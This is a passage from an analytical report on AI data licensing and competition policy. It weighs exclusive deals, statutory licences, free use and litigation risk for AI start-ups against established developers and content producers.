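Of García's four sellers, only the Times has a single announced buyer, and the Times is suing two of the other likely buyers. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas also describe most licences as non-exclusive. The contracts could still contain undisclosed exclusive rights. The Associated Press sold an archive to one developer, a live feed to another and polling data to a third, so each could have sole rights to what it bought. Peukert adds that early access or volume discounts can put rivals at a disadvantage without an exclusivity clause. García makes a similar point about payment in kind, since a start-up has no cutting-edge AI tools to offer a publisher as part of the price.

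García proposes a compulsory licence that would apply only to content sold exclusively. A producer could sell exclusively for about six months, after which any developer could license the same content at a rate set by law. The rate would be slightly worse for the producer than a private deal, to encourage sales to several buyers from the start. If most deals are already non-exclusive, the licence would rarely apply and would cost producers little. But it would not help a start-up that cannot afford the $50 million licence a publisher offers to everyone.

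### Do fewer buyers pay less?

In the earlier example, where each hour of an original creator's work earns every developer $100, a single developer would offer $50 an hour, and two would offer a combined $67. With *n* developers, the total is 100*n*/(*n* + 1) dollars, or $89 for eight. If six of the eight closed and their users gave up on AI, the creator's pay would fall to $67 an hour.

Users would more likely move to the developers that remain. If one of two developers took over all the other's users, each hour of work would earn it $200, and its best offer would be $100, more than the $67 the two had paid together. It would offer more because it could no longer rely on the other developer to pay part of the bill. Peukert's conclusion therefore doesn't necessarily hold for content that several buyers can use at once.

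Concentration among AI developers hurts producers with loyal audiences the most, because they can now use competition between developers to bargain. A developer that would lose 1 million users worth $20 each by dropping a publisher has a strong reason to pay it. If no other assistant exists, most of those users will stay anyway, and the publisher loses its leverage.

### Paying for what may be free

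Lemley and Noti-Victor, two law professors, ask why developers would buy licences for training while arguing in court that they don't need them. Developers defend training as fair use partly by arguing that it takes no income from an existing licensing market, but each deal helps to create such a market. Amazon and the Times had no lawsuit to settle when they made their deal.

One explanation Lemley and Noti-Victor offer for AI licensing deals is "anticompetitive acquiescence", in which a large company accepts a cost because it will hurt rivals more. OpenAI trained its early models without paying for licenses. If its deals later lead judges to find that a licensing market exists, newcomers will have to pay from the start or take a greater legal risk. Lemley and Noti-Victor compare this to music streaming, where the established services paid certain royalties for almost a decade without objecting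 that they might be paying twice. Congress then required all services to pay them.

Sag's simpler explanation for many of the deals is that developers are buying access. Reddit doesn't own the copyright in its users' posts and couldn't sue a developer for copying them, so Google and OpenAI are paying for a reliable supply. OpenAI's contracts with News Corp and the German publisher Axel Springer cover paywalled articles and summaries in ChatGPT. Each large developer would also prefer that the others pay to keep newcomers out. Lemley and Noti-Victor accept that companies have other reasons to sign, and that hurting competitors may only be an added benefit.

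Jing (2026), in *Fears of Anticompetitive Acquiescence in AI Copyright Do Not Survive Empiricism*, objects that a precedent harms start-ups only if someone enforces it against them. Suppose a publisher has a 30 percent chance of winning and a trial costs it $5 million. If it sues a start-up with $3 million in the bank, it can expect to collect $900,000, for a net loss of $4.1 million. Consistent with this reasoning, publishers and artists have mostly sued companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Midjourney, and have largely left small start-ups alone. Similarly, in research that Jing cites, patent owners that make no products of their own were about twice as likely to sue a company if it had unusually large cash holdings.

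Ross Intelligence is an exception, since it was a start-up when Thomson Reuters sued it, though it competed directly with Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The threat of a suit can also do damage without a trial, because investors may avoid a company that will become worth suing as soon as it succeeds. Jing thinks this effect should be small if investors know that publishers leave poor companies alone, but investors mostly back start-ups in the hope that they will grow rich.

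So far, the deals haven't changed the law in the way Lemley and Noti-Victor fear. Neither Alsup nor Chhabria counted lost training fees against fair use, though the Texaco ruling shows that a licensing market can sway a court. Lemley and Noti-Victor want judges to examine settlements for harm to competitors and to give licensing deals little weight in fair use decisions. Lemley represents Anthropic and Stability AI in pending cases, and giving the deals little weight would help them as well as newcomers.

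### Licence fees and computing bills

Licence fees are tiny compared with what the largest companies spend on computing. The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and expected to spend $660 billion in 2026, according to the OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets*. Known revenue from AI data licensing since 2023 totals about $3.2 billion, or 0.5 percent of the 2026 figure. Publishers hope that direct licensing will reach as much as $30 billion within a decade. Public Knowledge's *Is There a Middle Ground in the Tug of War* compares this with an estimated $7 trillion of spending on AI infrastructure over the same period.

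These totals overstate the gap somewhat, because the technology companies rent much of their computing capacity to others and don't use all of it for AI. But a newcomer that wants to train a leading model from scratch would have to spend far more on chips than on content. *Is Data Really A Barrier to Entry?* (2026), a legal paper, concludes that access to data isn't currently a barrier in generative AI. Barnett (2026) sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage and more reason to enforce copyright, so that people keep financing high-quality creative work.

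Licence fees can be a larger share of costs for a company that doesn't train its own model. Yahoo's Scout runs mainly on Anthropic's Claude, so Yahoo didn't have to pay for a training run, but it does need a steady supply of current articles. For a small search assistant built this way, content could be one of the largest costs. Licence fees would also matter more to all AI companies if collectives won close to the 15 to 35 percent of revenue that Mather Economics estimated.

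New AI developers have continued to enter the market as licensing deals have multiplied. The OECD counted 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number offering the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight over three years, and few stayed in that group for more than a few months. Quality-adjusted prices fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026.

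Anyone can download a strong model and build on it. The OECD finds that open-source development has lowered the cost of entry and put pressure on established companies' prices. A start-up that uses a downloaded model needs no training licences of its own, but it still needs a source of current news.

This record is good evidence that voluntary deals haven't closed the market. It can't show what would happen if every developer needed a licence, because developers could train without one at their own legal risk. The OECD still lists exclusive data partnerships among the risks to competition.

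### Who benefits from free copying

Making content free to use would remove the cost of licences. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, argue that the limits on copyright protect competition, and that tightening copyright would strengthen the largest technology companies. Under Alsup's ruling, a newcomer could buy all 482,460 books in the Anthropic settlement at $20 a copy, for less than $10 million, and train on them without a licence, whereas Anthropic paid $1.5 billion for having used pirated copies.

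Copyhype (2025), a copyright blog, replies that collecting and processing data is expensive even when nobody charges for the data, and that this favours established companies too. These companies also benefited from copying the web before many sites began blocking AI bots. Public datasets such as Common Crawl's give newcomers much of the older material, but not the pages that sites have closed since. Even if a court ruled that copying is fair use, Reddit would not have to open its posts to a start-up.

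Google can still reach many pages that other AI developers can't, because few publishers can afford to block its search crawler. *Groundhog Day for Publishers*, a white paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, notes that Google's search engine also gives its AI answers a distribution channel that rivals lack.

Radsch's *Layered Data, Layered Power* (2026) sorts developers' data into what they collect from their own users, what they license, what they take from the public web and what their models generate. Each kind makes the others more useful to companies that have all four. Free use gives developers access only to the public web, so a newcomer would still lack Google's record of what people search for and click on.

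*Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024), a survey of the economics of AI markets, comes close to reversing Peukert's argument. It finds that whether companies can trade data with one another is a key factor in whether market power emerges and lasts. According to a summary of the survey (Gans, 2024/2026), an established company could share its training data at no cost but refuses to, even for payment, because that would help its competitors. On this view, newcomers benefit when producers sell to anyone, because they can then buy some of the data that larger rivals would not share.

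### Free use, private deals or one licence for all

Peukert proposes a statutory licence that would let any qualified developer train on copyrighted web material for a regulated fee. Large developers would pay more in total, and every producer could claim a share of the fees.

| | Large developer pays | Small developer pays | Producers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Private deals at one price | $300m | Nothing, and does without the content | $300m |
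| Licence open to all at 3% of revenue | $300m | $3m | $303m |
| Licence open to all at 1% of revenue | $100m | $1m | $101m |

At 3 percent, opening the licence to everyone helps the newcomer at no cost to producers. Cutting the rate to 1 percent is a poor way to help the newcomer further, because $200 million of the $202 million that producers lose goes to the large developer. Exempting the first $100 million of every developer's revenue from the 3 percent fee would mean the newcomer pays nothing, and would cost producers only $6 million.

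Private deals pay the few producers that can negotiate. A statutory licence could also pay local newspapers and individual writers, but Sag doubts that much would reach them, because nobody can trace which works shaped a model's answers. A fund would therefore have to pay every claimant the same amount. If it divided $1 billion among a billion people who had posted something online, each would get $1, the smallest direct deposit that the songwriters' society ASCAP makes.

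Gans (2024), in *Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, proposes letting AI developers train on everything and letting creators whose losses exceed a threshold sue afterward for lost profits. In the model, many creators choose the quality of their work, and one AI provider then trains on it. Some users get a close imitation from the AI and stop buying the original. In the simplest version, a creator who expects to lose a fifth of demand this way lowers the quality of the work by a fifth. Full copyright prevents the loss but also keeps the work out of training, because Gans assumes that the parties can't negotiate over so much content. Society does better without copyright when the content is very useful for training and the harm is small. Gans finds that the proposed rule can be better than either full copyright or none.

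The model has only one AI provider, so it can't show what happens to newcomers. The rule should still suit them, because a developer with few users does little harm and would owe little. Producers would have to prove their losses, which is difficult against OpenAI and hardly worth attempting against a start-up. Gans also notes that copyright protection can be the better choice when the two sides can negotiate, as they usually can over content for grounding.

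Some measures would help newcomers but hurt producers, or the reverse. If judges ignored licensing deals when deciding fair use, start-ups would face less risk, but publishers would lose an argument that could raise their settlements. A ban on exclusive contracts would keep content available to newcomers, but an original creator with two bidders could earn up to $100 an hour with exclusivity and only $67 without it. Collective licensing involves a similar trade-off. Jing expects that a body with standard licences and claims could pursue small developers cheaply, and might then find them worth suing.

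The conflict is sharpest over new articles, where a publisher's main leverage is refusing to license them. A licence open to every developer on equal terms could let a start-up build a search assistant to compete with Google's. It would also give Google the right to use articles in its AI answers, a use that British rules have only recently allowed publishers to refuse.
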